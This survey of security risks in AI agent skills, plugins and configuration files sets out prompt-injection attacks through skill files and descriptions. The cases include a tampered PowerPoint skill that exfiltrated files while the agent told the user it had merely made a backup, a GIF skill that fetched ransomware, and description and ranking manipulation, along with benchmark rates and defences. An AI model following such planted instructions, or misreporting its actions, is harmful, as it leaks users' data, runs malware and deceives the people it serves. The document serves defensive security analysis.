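# Security Risks of Agent Skills and Agent Configuration Files, Compared with Earlier Changes in How Software Is Written and Shared

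## What skills, plugins and agent configuration files are and how an agent loads them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. A program called the runtime passes the user's request to the model, carries out the file reads, commands and network calls the model specifies, and returns the results to it. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known runtimes, both built mainly for programmers.

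Users extend an agent with skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts, and with plugins, which bundle skills and other parts for installation. Configuration files also shape what an agent does, and they often come with a software project and take effect for anyone who opens it. Skills date only from October 2025 but are already numerous. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@Skills*, counted 56,804 public skills in 1,133 GitHub repositories in July 2026. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, put the number of packages in community marketplaces in the hundreds of thousands, so the total depends heavily on what is counted.

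Compilers, document macros and package managers had already led people to run instructions they had not read line by line, and each brought its own security problems. Comparing those cases with agents first requires knowing what an agent reads, when it reads it, and which parts of it are enforced.

### The skill format

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard for the format, a skill is a directory with at least one file in it, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header in YAML, a plain notation for names and values, and continues in Markdown, which is ordinary text with light formatting marks. A small, harmless skill for PDF files might look like this:

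```
---
name: pdf-processing
description: Extract text from PDF files and fill in PDF forms.
  Use for any task that involves a PDF.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python:*)
---

# Working with PDF files

To get the text of a PDF, run scripts/extract.py on it
and work from what the script prints.

To fill in a form, read references/FORMS.md first.

Never overwrite the user's original file.
```

The SKILL.md header requires only a name and a description. The name can be up to 64 characters long and must match the folder's name. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields can hold a licence, a note on the environment the skill needs, and any other metadata. Another optional field, allowed-tools, lists tools the author wants pre-approved, but some runtimes ignore it. The text below the header can take any format. The folder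 can also contain scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

The format does not enforce the safety rule in the last line of the example. Like the lines above it, the rule is only text for the model to read.

The location of a skill's folder determines who gets the skill. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill in the user's home directory is available in all of that user's projects on the machine, while a skill committed to a repository is available to everyone who works in that repository. A user can therefore acquire a skill by opening someone else's project, without visiting a marketplace.

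### How a skill loads

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and the full contents of dozens of skills would leave too little room for the task. Runtimes therefore load skills in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure.

At startup, the runtime puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation. The specification allots about 100 tokens to each skill (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Yin and colleagues measured 50 to 280. Every installed skill therefore adds a little text to the model's input in every session, even if nobody uses the skill.

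The model compares a request with the skill descriptions and, if it judges one relevant, reads that skill's whole SKILL.md file. The specification recommends keeping the file's body under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. The match depends on how the model reads a description written by the skill's own author, rather than on an index or fixed rule, and some authors write their descriptions with this in mind. Yin and colleagues found that the main skill of the payments company Stripe has roughly 150 words on when to trigger it and when not to. They also estimate that fewer than a hundred skills per agent can trigger reliably. That estimate deserves some caution because they are promoting a delivery method that avoids installation, but anyone can check the padded descriptions. A description in that style instructs the model before it has chosen any skill.

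The agent loads further files and runs scripts only when needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a PDF skill. When a user asks for help with a form, the model reads SKILL.md, which points to a second file on form-filling, and then reads that file too. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts all the fields of a form. The model can run the script and receive its output without loading either the script or the PDF into its context.

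Skills include scripts for jobs such as sorting a list because running code takes less computation than using a model, and code does the same thing each time. But Li and colleagues point out that the agent then acts on a result without having seen the code that produced it. The model can read a script like any other file, but it doesn't normally need to.

Claude Code departs from this sequence in a few ways. A user can call a skill by typing its name, without the model judging whether it is relevant. An author can also forbid automatic loading, which keeps the skill's description out of the context as well. More important for security, an author can mark a line in the body as a command, which the runtime runs when the skill loads, without any decision by the model. The command's output replaces the line before the model sees any of the text. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that summarises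 recent changes to a project and uses such a command to list them.

### Configuration files: prose and settings

Configuration files come in two kinds, and the difference lies in what acts on them.

CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are prose files written for the model. Developers use them for information they would otherwise have to repeat every session, such as build commands, naming conventions and project layout. At launch, Claude Code joins the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it and places them in the context. It loads those in subdirectories when the model opens something there. Several agents use AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads it by default where it finds no CLAUDE.md. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps similar prose files in its workspace, including AGENTS.md and SOUL.md. Anthropic describes its own prose files as "context, not enforced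 configuration". For blocking an action regardless of what the model decides, it recommends a hook, which is a command that the runtime runs at a fixed moment.

Settings files configure the runtime. In Claude Code the main one is settings.json. A sample file from Anthropic lets the agent run a project's test commands without asking, but forbids it from using the download tool curl or reading the files where developers usually keep passwords and keys. settings.json can also define hooks and set environment variables, the named values that programs read when they start. A separate file, .mcp.json, lists a project's MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent more tools.

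*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) arranges these controls in four layers. Written instructions are only advisory. The other three layers are enforced, and they are permission rules, sandboxes (limits on the files, addresses and processes that a program can reach) and isolation by the operating system. Soldani considers confusing these layers the most common cause of loss of control, though this is a practitioner's judgement and not based on a count of incidents. The layers are easy to confuse because an advisory instruction in CLAUDE.md never to read the secrets folder looks much like an enforced rule in settings.json that blocks reading it.

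Both kinds of file are declarative, meaning that the author states what is wanted and the runtime or the model works out the steps. The runtime enforces a rule that denies access to a file, and it applies the rule the same way every time. An instruction such as "Run the tests before committing" doesn't specify which command to run, in which directory, or what to do when a test fails. The model decides these details each time, and Anthropic warns that it may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. The body of a skill is also a prose instruction of this kind, even when it is written as numbered steps. A reviewer can work out the effect of a permission rule from the rule and the runtime's manual, but Li and colleagues note that inspecting prose does not reveal everything it will lead an agent to do across all the requests users might make.

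Both kinds can arrive with a repository. Claude Code's project settings are in a .claude folder, with CLAUDE.md and .mcp.json beside it at the top level. According to Anthropic's April 2026 documentation, project settings override the user's general settings and are overridden only by the user's local settings for that project, command-line options and an organisation's managed policy. Claude Code ignores some keys in a shared project file, such as the one that sets where the agent stores its memory notes, but a person who can commit to the repository can still change what the agent reads and some of the settings the runtime applies.

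### From ChatGPT plugins to skills

Skills are the third widely used way of extending a language model, and their two predecessors were more restrictive. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in 2023. Developers listed a service's operations and their parameter types in a machine-readable OpenAPI manifest, and the model could call only those operations. The plugin's code ran on the developer's servers. Users enabled plugins separately for each conversation, and each plugin had to pass automated and human review before entering the store. Adoption was low. Writing a manifest took programming skill, and typed calls to a remote server could not express a procedure with many steps. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut the system down on 9 April.

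Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to address a different problem. Connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations; with a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one. MCP kept typed operations, but an MCP server may run on the user's own machine with the user's access, and people usually install servers straight from source repositories, with no review step. Anthropic later gave up sole control of the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced at its December launch that its founding projects included MCP and OpenAI's AGENTS.md.

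Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Authors now only had to be able to write instructions and no longer needed a manifest or a server. Li and colleagues compare the three mechanisms in detail, and the table below summarizes their findings.

| Property | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A typed list of operations | Typed tools with prose descriptions | Free prose |
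| Separation of instructions from data | Yes | Partial: results arrive as text beside the instructions | None |
| Declaration of what the extension can reach | Complete and binding | Covers the tools, not the files or addresses the server itself uses | None required |
| What the user's approval covers | One conversation | The server from installation on; some clients also ask before each call | All later sessions, including after the content changes |
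| Where code runs | The provider's servers | A remote server or the user's machine | A managed environment or the user's machine |
| Isolation from the user's machine | Built in | For local servers, only if the client adds it | Depends on the runtime, often optional |
| Review before publication | Mandatory | None | None required by the major community marketplaces |
| Work needed to publish | A manifest and a running service | A server that follows the protocol | One Markdown file |

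With MCP, users lost central review, the guarantee that code ran somewhere other than their own computers, and approval limited to one conversation. With skills, they also lost the typed interface, and with it any binding statement of what an extension may do. The rows on location and isolation differ from the rest because the skills standard doesn't specify either. The same SKILL.md runs in a managed environment on Anthropic's API and on the user's own computer under Claude Code, which now offers optional isolation. Li and colleagues argue that the most serious loss comes from how these properties combine. A runtime can confine a skill to a sandbox, but nobody can check whether the sandbox suits the skill, because skills aren't required to declare what they need.

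Their grades rest on specifications and vendors' documents, not on measured attacks, and those in the plugin column are probably too favorable. A typed field can still contain hostile text, and such text in one service's reply could lead the model to misuse another plugin that the user had enabled. The manifest limited which calls a deceived model could make. This is a real protection, but a narrower one than a clean separation of instructions from data.

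The word "plugin" had come to mean different things in different agents. Yin and colleagues found that a plugin contains skills in one agent but is a separate category alongside them in another. Maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel therefore agreed on a common packaging format, Agent Plugins 1.0. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) presented the format on 6 August 2026. A plugin in this format is a directory with a short manifest, a folder of skills, a file of MCP server settings, and optional folders for extras specific to one client, such as hooks. Google joined the maintainers at once. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced general support on all Copilot plans on 12 August, with one marketplace available by default. Claude Code, which has its own plugin format, was not on Kirschner's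 list of compatible clients.

The new format does not restore any of the lost constraints, and its makers did not intend it to. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) write in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that version 1.0 leaves out an installation mechanism, a permission model, sandboxing requirements, and any check on who made a package. They justify this by saying that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That is reasonable for a packaging standard, but it means that one package can now reach many agents unchanged, while the safeguards applied to it depend on which agent opens it.

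### Prompt injection and the attacker

A prompt injection is text that an attacker writes to make a model act against its user and places where the model will read it. Databases had a related weakness, in which a value typed into a web form could become part of a command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately. Language models have no such separation. The system prompt, the skill, the user's request and a fetched web page all reach the model as text, and it has to infer from wording and position which parts to follow. An injection is direct when the hostile text is in the skill itself, and indirect when it is in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a tool's output or, in Soldani's example, a comment on a proposed code change.

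Li and colleagues argue that skills make matters worse because their text carries the authority of an operator, the party that sets an agent up, rather than that of ordinary content. This is fair for names and descriptions, which sit in the system prompt. It is less clear for the body, because the specification doesn't assign it a level of authority and Claude Code adds it to the conversation as a message. Li and colleagues also report that models differ in how they respond to the same attack from a skill.

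An attacker needs only to publish a skill, alter a repository that somebody will open with an agent, or control a page that a skill tells the agent to read. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can also change a skill after people have installed it, take over an honest author's account, register the name of a software package that a skill's script will download, and inflate download counts. The attacker may aim to run code on the user's machine, send private data out, change how the agent behaves in later sessions, or turn it to some other task while the user believes the work is going normally.

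This attacker cannot change the model or its training, break encryption, force anyone to install anything, or access the machine except through what the skill or repository provides. Li and colleagues also exclude programming errors in the runtime. That exclusion is sensible for skills but harder to justify for configuration files, because a runtime that acts on a stranger's settings before asking the user is itself defective, and an attacker who can alter the repository can exploit that defect.

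## Harmful instructions written in ordinary language

Before skills existed, researchers studied prompt injection in web pages, emails and documents, and most of their defences treat this material as data. Spotlighting marks retrieved text with delimiters so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. With an instruction hierarchy, developers train a model to prioritise the operator's system prompt over the user's request, and the user's request over anything a tool returns. Structured queries put the prompt and the data in separate channels, and developers train the model to ignore instructions in the data channel.

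A skill does not fit this scheme, because the user installed it to have its instructions followed. Treating the whole file as data would make the skill useless. The model therefore has to judge which instructions are harmful, even though they have the same authority as the useful ones around them. This is much harder than noticing that a web page contains instructions at all.

Skills also make the attacker's work easier. An attacker who puts instructions in a web page or an email may have to hide them from human readers and refine the wording until the model obeys. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) point out in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that an attack through a skill needs neither step. Skill files are long, many of their users are not programmers, and one more plain instruction does not look out of place.

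Li and colleagues conclude that instruction hierarchies and structured queries are "architecturally inapplicable" to skills because the malicious text is already in the layer that these schemes trust. Whether they are right depends partly on how agents behave when a skill conflicts with a higher-ranking rule, which later experiments have measured.

### The same backup rule in two companies

Suppose a skill for editing presentations includes, among its rules on fonts and layout, an instruction to upload a copy of every changed file to a certain server. If the company using the skill owns the server and requires backups, an agent that skips the instruction leaves people's work unprotected. If the company has no connection to the server, an agent that follows the instruction gives the company's documents to a stranger. The skill file can be identical in both cases, so an agent cannot tell from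 the file who runs the server or what the company has authorised. Adding a line that says the server is approved would not help, because an attacker could add the same line.

Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko carried out this attack eight days after Anthropic launched skills. They took Anthropic's PowerPoint skill and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands, and the experimenters chose the option not to be asked again. That approval also covered the upload, and Claude Code then told the user it had made a backup.

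The web version of Claude blocked the script because its environment allowed connections only to package managers. The experimenters then changed the skill so that Claude's answer included a link whose address contained a password from the presentation. Opening the link would leak the password. The experimenters showed that a single sentence of ordinary English was enough for an attack, but they gave no success rates for either one, and the first depends on the user approving permission requests without checking them.

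### How often agents follow such instructions

Four months later, *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed, using a benchmark built from 23 skills and 202 pairings of a planted instruction with a user's task. In 76 pairings, the planted instruction is one no agent should ever follow. One example, presented as a data-security guideline in a Python skill, tells the agent to encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords away and delete the originals. The other 126 pairings use what the paper calls contextual instructions, which, like the backup rule, are harmless or harmful depending on the setting.

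They ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own runtime. Without a policy, the share of cases in which agents carried out contextual instructions ranged from 41.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. Not all of these are failures, because an agent without a policy has no information about whether the backup is wanted. The results for plainly harmful instructions are easier to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 8.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 46.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%. Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models, so more capable models were not always more resistant.

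Moving the harmful line to another place in the file changed the outcome more than changing the user's task did, so an attacker who tries several positions will succeed more often than the single-run rates suggest. Contextual attacks that put the harmful code in a script succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for instructions written directly in SKILL.md. In many cases, the model ran the script without reading it first.

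To resolve the ambiguity of the contextual instructions, Schmotz and colleagues wrote two policies for each one and placed one or the other in the system prompt. For the backup rule, one policy authorises backups to the central server, and the other forbids transfers to unapproved destinations. Across three models, agents carried out the planted instructions in 46.8% of runs with no policy, 43.1% with the authorising policy and 26.1% with the forbidding one. Permission therefore did not raise the rate, and agents left more than half of the authorised instructions undone. Similarly, most of the language models that screened skills for danger still rejected a skill after a policy had approved its unusual line.

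Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They took 471 Linux attack commands from a public library for security testing and had six language models each write an innocent one-sentence description of every command. This produced 2,826 skill files, each presenting its command as a required setup step. The user's task was to build a simple web app. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, accepted the harmful step in 95.5 to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, in 71.6 to 74.0%. Both figures in each range come from the same runs, labelled in two ways. The lower figure counts runs that a majority of three small language models labelled as accepting the step, and the higher figure adds runs in which the agent had clearly committed to the step but the majority vote missed it.

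Success here means the agent said it would run the command. Yang and colleagues could confirm that a command actually ran in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to their 120-second time limit and a restrictive sandbox, but that explanation fits poorly with their preliminary runs, in which 120 seconds was enough for both agents to invoke or decline the command. The Qwen figure is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. The three judges' individual figures were 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%, and their agreement was no better than chance. A human check of a sample gave an estimate of 70.9%, which supports the majority vote but rests on one author's labels.

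The set-up also favoured the attacker. The agents had blanket approval for every action and were told in the request to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The experiment therefore shows how readily an agent accepts a step that a project presents as mandatory, but it is weaker evidence of how often real damage would follow.

Yang and colleagues found that agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent never mentioned the setup step, or mentioned it and went on to write the app. An attack that fails because the agent overlooked it may work on the next attempt. Qwen Code, unlike Gemini CLI, sometimes declined the step because it had nothing to do with a web app. The quality of the disguise made little difference, since descriptions written by Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can run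 at home, were about as effective as those from OpenAI's models.

In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) required evidence of actual harm. They built 155 attacks into 47 ordinary tasks and wrote a separate program for each attack to check the files and logs left after the run for signs of harm, such as leaked content or a falsified memory record. The attacker could alter the skill and supporting material such as helper scripts, stored notes and reference documents. The attack success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, at 15.5%, and highest against the Chinese model GLM-5.1 in Codex, at 50.3%. Against GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, it was 33.5%. Changing only the runtime can therefore change a model's result considerably, although MiniMax-M2.7 did about equally badly in both.

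Misleading context, such as false examples and references, succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for tampering with the programs that run the code. Jin and colleagues suggest that the agents treated changes to runnable code more cautiously than bad advice. Attacks also succeeded when the agent fully completed the user's task, so a satisfactory result doesn't show that the skill was safe.

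All three groups tested Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI, and the results show how much a rate depends on the test.

| Test | What counted as success | Rate for Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues, plainly harmful instructions | The agent carried out the instruction | 62.2% |
| Schmotz and colleagues, contextual instructions without a policy | The agent carried out the instruction | 79.0% |
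| Yang and colleagues | The agent declared that it would run the command | 95.5–96.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | A program found traces of the harm after the run | 48.4% |

### Models from the second half of 2026

The models in these experiments had all been released by May 2026, so their rates should not be treated as current. The closest figures for later models concern indirect injection, not skill files. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces them from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% against two other versions of GPT-5.6.

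A low success rate for attacks through poisoned web pages does not show that a model is protected against a harmful skill. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time in that comparison, while Jin and colleagues' skill attacks succeeded against it in 41.8% of cases with one run each. The two tests use different attacks and count different harms, so the gap does not measure how much harder it is to defend against harmful skills.

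Later Anthropic models have improved further at resisting indirect injection, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their system card. The commentary also says that Mythos 5.1 has a relative weakness: it accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. This matters for skills because a harmful line in a skill often amounts to such a claim, for example that the company has approved a server.

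### Whether ranking instructions can help

Li and colleagues' claim holds within a skill file. A hierarchy ranks instructions by source, so it can't separate the good and bad lines of a skill, which have the same source. Moving the whole file to the data channel of a structured query would disable the good lines along with the bad. Some stricter defences fix the agent's permitted steps in advance from the user's request, so that nothing the agent reads later can add a step. This conflicts with the purpose of a skill, which is to add steps.

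Ranking instructions by authority can still help in some cases. Li and colleagues read the skills standard as giving an installed skill the same operator-level authority as the system prompt, but they note that the model and the runtime determine what happens when a skill conflicts with the user's request. If a runtime ranked the body of a skill below the company's policy and the user's request, the model would have grounds to refuse whenever a higher-ranking rule forbids what the skill demands. Schmotz and colleagues' forbidding policies come close to testing this arrangement, and they cut the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%. The benefit varied greatly between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 responding well to the policies and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hardly changing its behaviour.

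Results from June 2026 on the same benchmark point in the same direction. The Wizwand leaderboard *Prompt Injection Attack Mitigation on Skill-Inject 139 sandboxes (full set)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 36% without a defence, and at 26.6% and 23% under two conditions whose labels suggest added system-prompt warnings. Two other defences, labelled only "static" and "dynamic", lowered the figure to 7.2% and 12.9% respectively. It is unclear from the labels how these two work, so their results are worth following up but are not proof that a hierarchy works.

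Jin and colleagues also tried putting written policy in a trusted skill and a trusted AGENTS.md file for Codex. This reduced successful attacks, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. A set of runtime guardrails they tested for Claude Code blocked several risky actions but did not lower the overall rate of successful attacks.

Another approach is to repair the skill before an agent uses it. *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a July 2027 conference, first checks a skill's files against nine safety properties. It then has a stand-in agent use the skill in a monitored environment, traces each violation to the text responsible, and rewrites that text. On Jin and colleagues' benchmark, 38.71% of attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded with the original skills and 19.35% with the repaired ones. For GPT-5.4, the repair lowered the rate from 46.45% to 29.68%.

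The repair method works around the missing boundary by monitoring what the instructions cause an agent to do, but it still requires information about what the user has authorised. An upload to a backup server looks the same under monitoring whether or not the company approves of the server, so someone has to supply that information from outside the skill.

### Attacks through the description

An attacker can influence an agent before it opens the body of a skill. Since the system prompt contains every installed skill's description, an instruction hidden there reaches the model even if the user never needs the skill. Li and colleagues note that this conflicts with how people usually review skills. A person who reads the body carefully but skims the header can miss an instruction in the description, which reaches the model more often than the body does.

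Schmotz and colleagues measured the effect by adding an attacker's sentence to the skill's description as well as the line in the body. Across three models, this raised the share of runs in which agents carried out the planted instruction from 38.7% to 52.8%. (The paper's table gives the average gain as 14.1 percentage points, but its text gives 10.6.) The increase was largest where a policy forbade the action, from 26.1% to 43.7%. The added sentence cancelled most of the policy's protection, since the same models reached 46.8% with no policy and no planted description. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description makes the harmful step look like part of the skill's normal behaviour before the model takes the warning into account.

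The model also chooses skills by their descriptions, and an attacker can exploit this without writing anything overtly harmful. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, took 100 skills from ClawHub, the registry of the OpenClaw assistant. They made four variants of each by adding one sentence to its description: an exaggeration of the skill's abilities, an instruction to prefer it, a claim of recent maintenance or an assurance that it was safe. They then gave an agent a suitable task and a choice between the original and one variant, which did the same thing.

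The agents chose the variant 77.6% of the time on average in 2,000 such trials per model with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. All four models chose the variant more than half the time, and Gemma and Qwen did so in more than 80% of trials. Exaggerated abilities and direct commands to prefer the skill worked best.

The preference was measured against chance rather than against the effect of a harmless sentence of the same length, so some of it may come simply from the longer description. Choosing between two near-identical skills is also simpler than a real choice among dozens. Even so, the result matters for anyone who installs a copy of a useful skill from an unknown author, because the agent may choose the copy most of the time based on its description, and the copy can work perfectly while carrying a harmful line in its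 body.

Saha and colleagues showed that wording can also influence which skills people find and install, before an agent chooses among them. Many registries search by comparing numerical representations of the query and of each skill's text. The researchers added about 20 tokens to the end of a skill's file, chosen by trial and error to bring its representation closer to that of a search word such as "travel". The added text can look like a string of loosely related words. With an OpenAI model doing the comparison, the altered skill outscored its original in 86% of cases and reached the top ten in 80% when ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category.

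ClawHub's ranking also counts downloads, which attackers can inflate. In tests with a local copy of the ranking formula, altered skills with an average number of downloads still beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Altered skills with no downloads beat other newly published skills in 94% of comparisons at launch, but only 40% an hour later, as the competing skills gained downloads.

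## What a skill is allowed to do, and what enforces it

Users and agents choose skills largely by their descriptions, but a description does not limit what a skill can do once installed. Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, called this a consent gap, in which users approve what they can see and the skill can then do much more.

### The consent gap

Li and colleagues express the gap in set notation. A is the set of all actions the agent can take, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. D is the subset of A that a skill declares in its description and the optional fields in its header. A user who installs the skill has in mind D, and perhaps the text of SKILL.md, but installation grants all of A. The consent gap is A \ D, the set of actions that are granted but not declared.

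For a skill that makes animated GIFs, D includes reading images and writing a GIF file. On an ordinary laptop with no isolation, A also includes opening the user's tax records and downloading and running a program. Since the specification doesn't restrict a skill to D, a GIF skill and a skill for administering servers have the same A on the same machine. A modest description may persuade more people to install a skill without limiting what the skill can do.

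Li and colleagues name three properties that widen the gap. A user's approval of a skill carries over to later sessions. It covers every kind of action, from reading a picture to deleting a folder. It also remains valid when the skill's content changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to a fixed version of its files.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with plugins. In an August 2026 guide to securing Claude Code plugins, the software company Red Hat notes that one installation covers all of a plugin's skills, scripts, commands, hooks and MCP server settings. A skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, and the user has not individually consented to any of these steps.

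Li and colleagues simplify when they describe A as granted without confirmation of individual actions. Claude Code asks before many writes and commands, so part of A becomes available only after another approval. The gap reappears within each approval whenever the user cannot tell what a command will do. Cherny's demonstration, which Li and colleagues use as their main example, worked despite such prompts.

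### A GIF skill that ran ransomware

Cherny, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, started with Anthropic's open-source GIF Creator skill and added one short function. Its name suggested that it processed the GIF after saving, but it downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. The function used ordinary programming libraries and suppressed error messages. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) reports that Cherny asked Claude Code where in the skill to put the change.

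The user saw a prompt to approve running the skill, with a warning that Claude might use the skill's instructions, code or files. They also saw the skill's main script, which looked normal, and the usual GIF workflow.

Axios reports that Claude reviewed the same script before running it but could not see the code that the script would download. Li and colleagues instead explain the attack by noting that a bundled script's source normally stays out of the model's context. Cherny's account fits the Axios version better. The difference matters for defence because a model that read every bundled script would still not have found the ransomware, which was not in the skill. At most, it could have flagged that a GIF tool has no reason to download and run a program.

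The GIF script ran, then the added function, then the downloaded script, and finally MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, which encrypted the files in Cherny's test environment. After the initial approval, there were no further prompts, warnings or log entries.

This was a controlled test, published in December 2025, not an attack on actual users. Cherny had reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October. Anthropic replied that it had designed skills to execute code, that users receive a warning first, and that they are responsible for running only skills they trust. Cherny and Anthropic agree on what happened but disagree on how much one warning can cover. The warning mentions code in general but doesn't specify which files the code will open or which addresses it will contact.

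### Declarations that do not bind

A runtime could close the gap by making D binding. The skill's author would list what the skill needs, and the runtime would block everything else. The optional header field allowed-tools looks like such a list, and Li and colleagues treat it as one. They report that Claude Code applies it, but that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, does not read it. They worry that a reviewer could test a skill where the restriction holds and a company could then deploy it where the restriction has no effect.

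The documentation supports them on the SDK. As of May 2026, Anthropic stated that the field does not apply there and that developers must control tool access in their own programs. Anthropic also provides an example in which the program itself pre-approves the tools that skills commonly need.

In Claude Code, however, the field grants permissions rather than restricting them. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation defines it as a list of tools the agent may use without asking permission during the turn that invokes the skill. The permission ends with the user's next message, and tools missing from the list stay available under the usual rules. The sample PDF skill shown earlier contains the line `allowed-tools: Read Bash(python:*)`, which would let the agent run Python commands without a prompt, and a Python program can do almost anything its user can. The field therefore lets a skill's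 author choose which permission prompts the user will not see. With a malicious skill, a runtime that ignores the field may be safer, provided its own settings are strict.

Claude Code has a separate field, disallowed-tools, that does take tools away while a skill is active. It is not part of the common standard, and its effect also ends with the next message. It can prevent accidents when a skill's author is honest, but a malicious author will leave it out.

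Claude Code enforces the option to forbid automatic loading of a skill by blocking the call if the model tries to start it. It also instructs the model not to carry out the same steps in some other way, but this second protection works only if the model follows the instruction.

Li and colleagues propose permissions modelled on those of Android phones, where users would approve particular kinds of action when they install a skill. Skill authors would have to list the files and addresses their skills need, and both the specification and the runtimes would have to change. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies a difficulty with this comparison. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can state its needs in advance, whereas an agent is given its task in ordinary language and the task changes during the work. This objection is weaker for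 a single skill, because the needs of a PDF skill, for example, are fairly predictable even if those of the agent using it are not.

### Rules that owners write for their own agents

Project owners also set limits, often as sentences in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined how many of these sentences Claude Code could enforce with its existing controls, such as permission rules and sandbox settings, without added code.

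Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "never" and "must". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180. Under a strict standard, a control matched only if it covered the rule's action, target, condition and required approver. Only 4.4% of the rules had such a control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%), compared with 14.3% under one practitioner's looser reading.

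A deny rule can enforce a ban on running `rails credentials` by blocking that exact command. The built-in controls cannot enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they match commands and file paths but do not inspect the content of a commit. A deny rule also cannot enforce an instruction to publish only for a release, because it would block publishing for releases too. Other instructions depend on the state of another system or on where some data came from, which the permission system cannot check.

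The remaining rules depend on how the model interprets them unless the team adds its own check, such as a secret scanner or a hook. Yan did not examine whether teams had added such checks or switched on the controls that did match, so 4.4% is not the share of rules actually enforced. The strict standard also excludes controls that would help only partly, such as one that makes the agent ask before every publication but cannot recognise a release.

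The sample leans towards small, recent projects, and the extraction missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that were checked in full. In a second collection of files, the language model matched 25.1%, which is probably too high because the practitioners rejected many of its matches in the first collection.

Yan's main concern is that owners who write a rule get no feedback on whether a control backs it. They can't tell from the wording, because some rules with "never" have a control and some don't, and the same is true of rules with "do not". Yan suggests that runtimes show beside each rule whether a control backs it. This would not enforce anything new, but owners would see which rules still need a control.

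McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how well agents follow an unenforced rule. The study ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a certain comment. The comment never appeared in sessions without the rule, so its presence showed that the agent was following the file. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of configuration files and the presence of a contradictory instruction.

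None of these changes had a detectable effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main test project, between 60% and about 68% of functions complied. The coding task mattered much more. Compliance was 84.4% for a small button component and 45.1% for reworking an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session, but this pattern was uneven across tasks, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code and produced no code in a quarter of its trials.

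These rates do not measure compliance with security rules, because an agent may take a ban on deleting a database more seriously than a request for an odd comment. They are still some evidence that an owner cannot make a rule dependable by shortening the file or moving the rule to the top. An agent may also need to follow a security rule every time, and even the highest of these rates is far below 100%.

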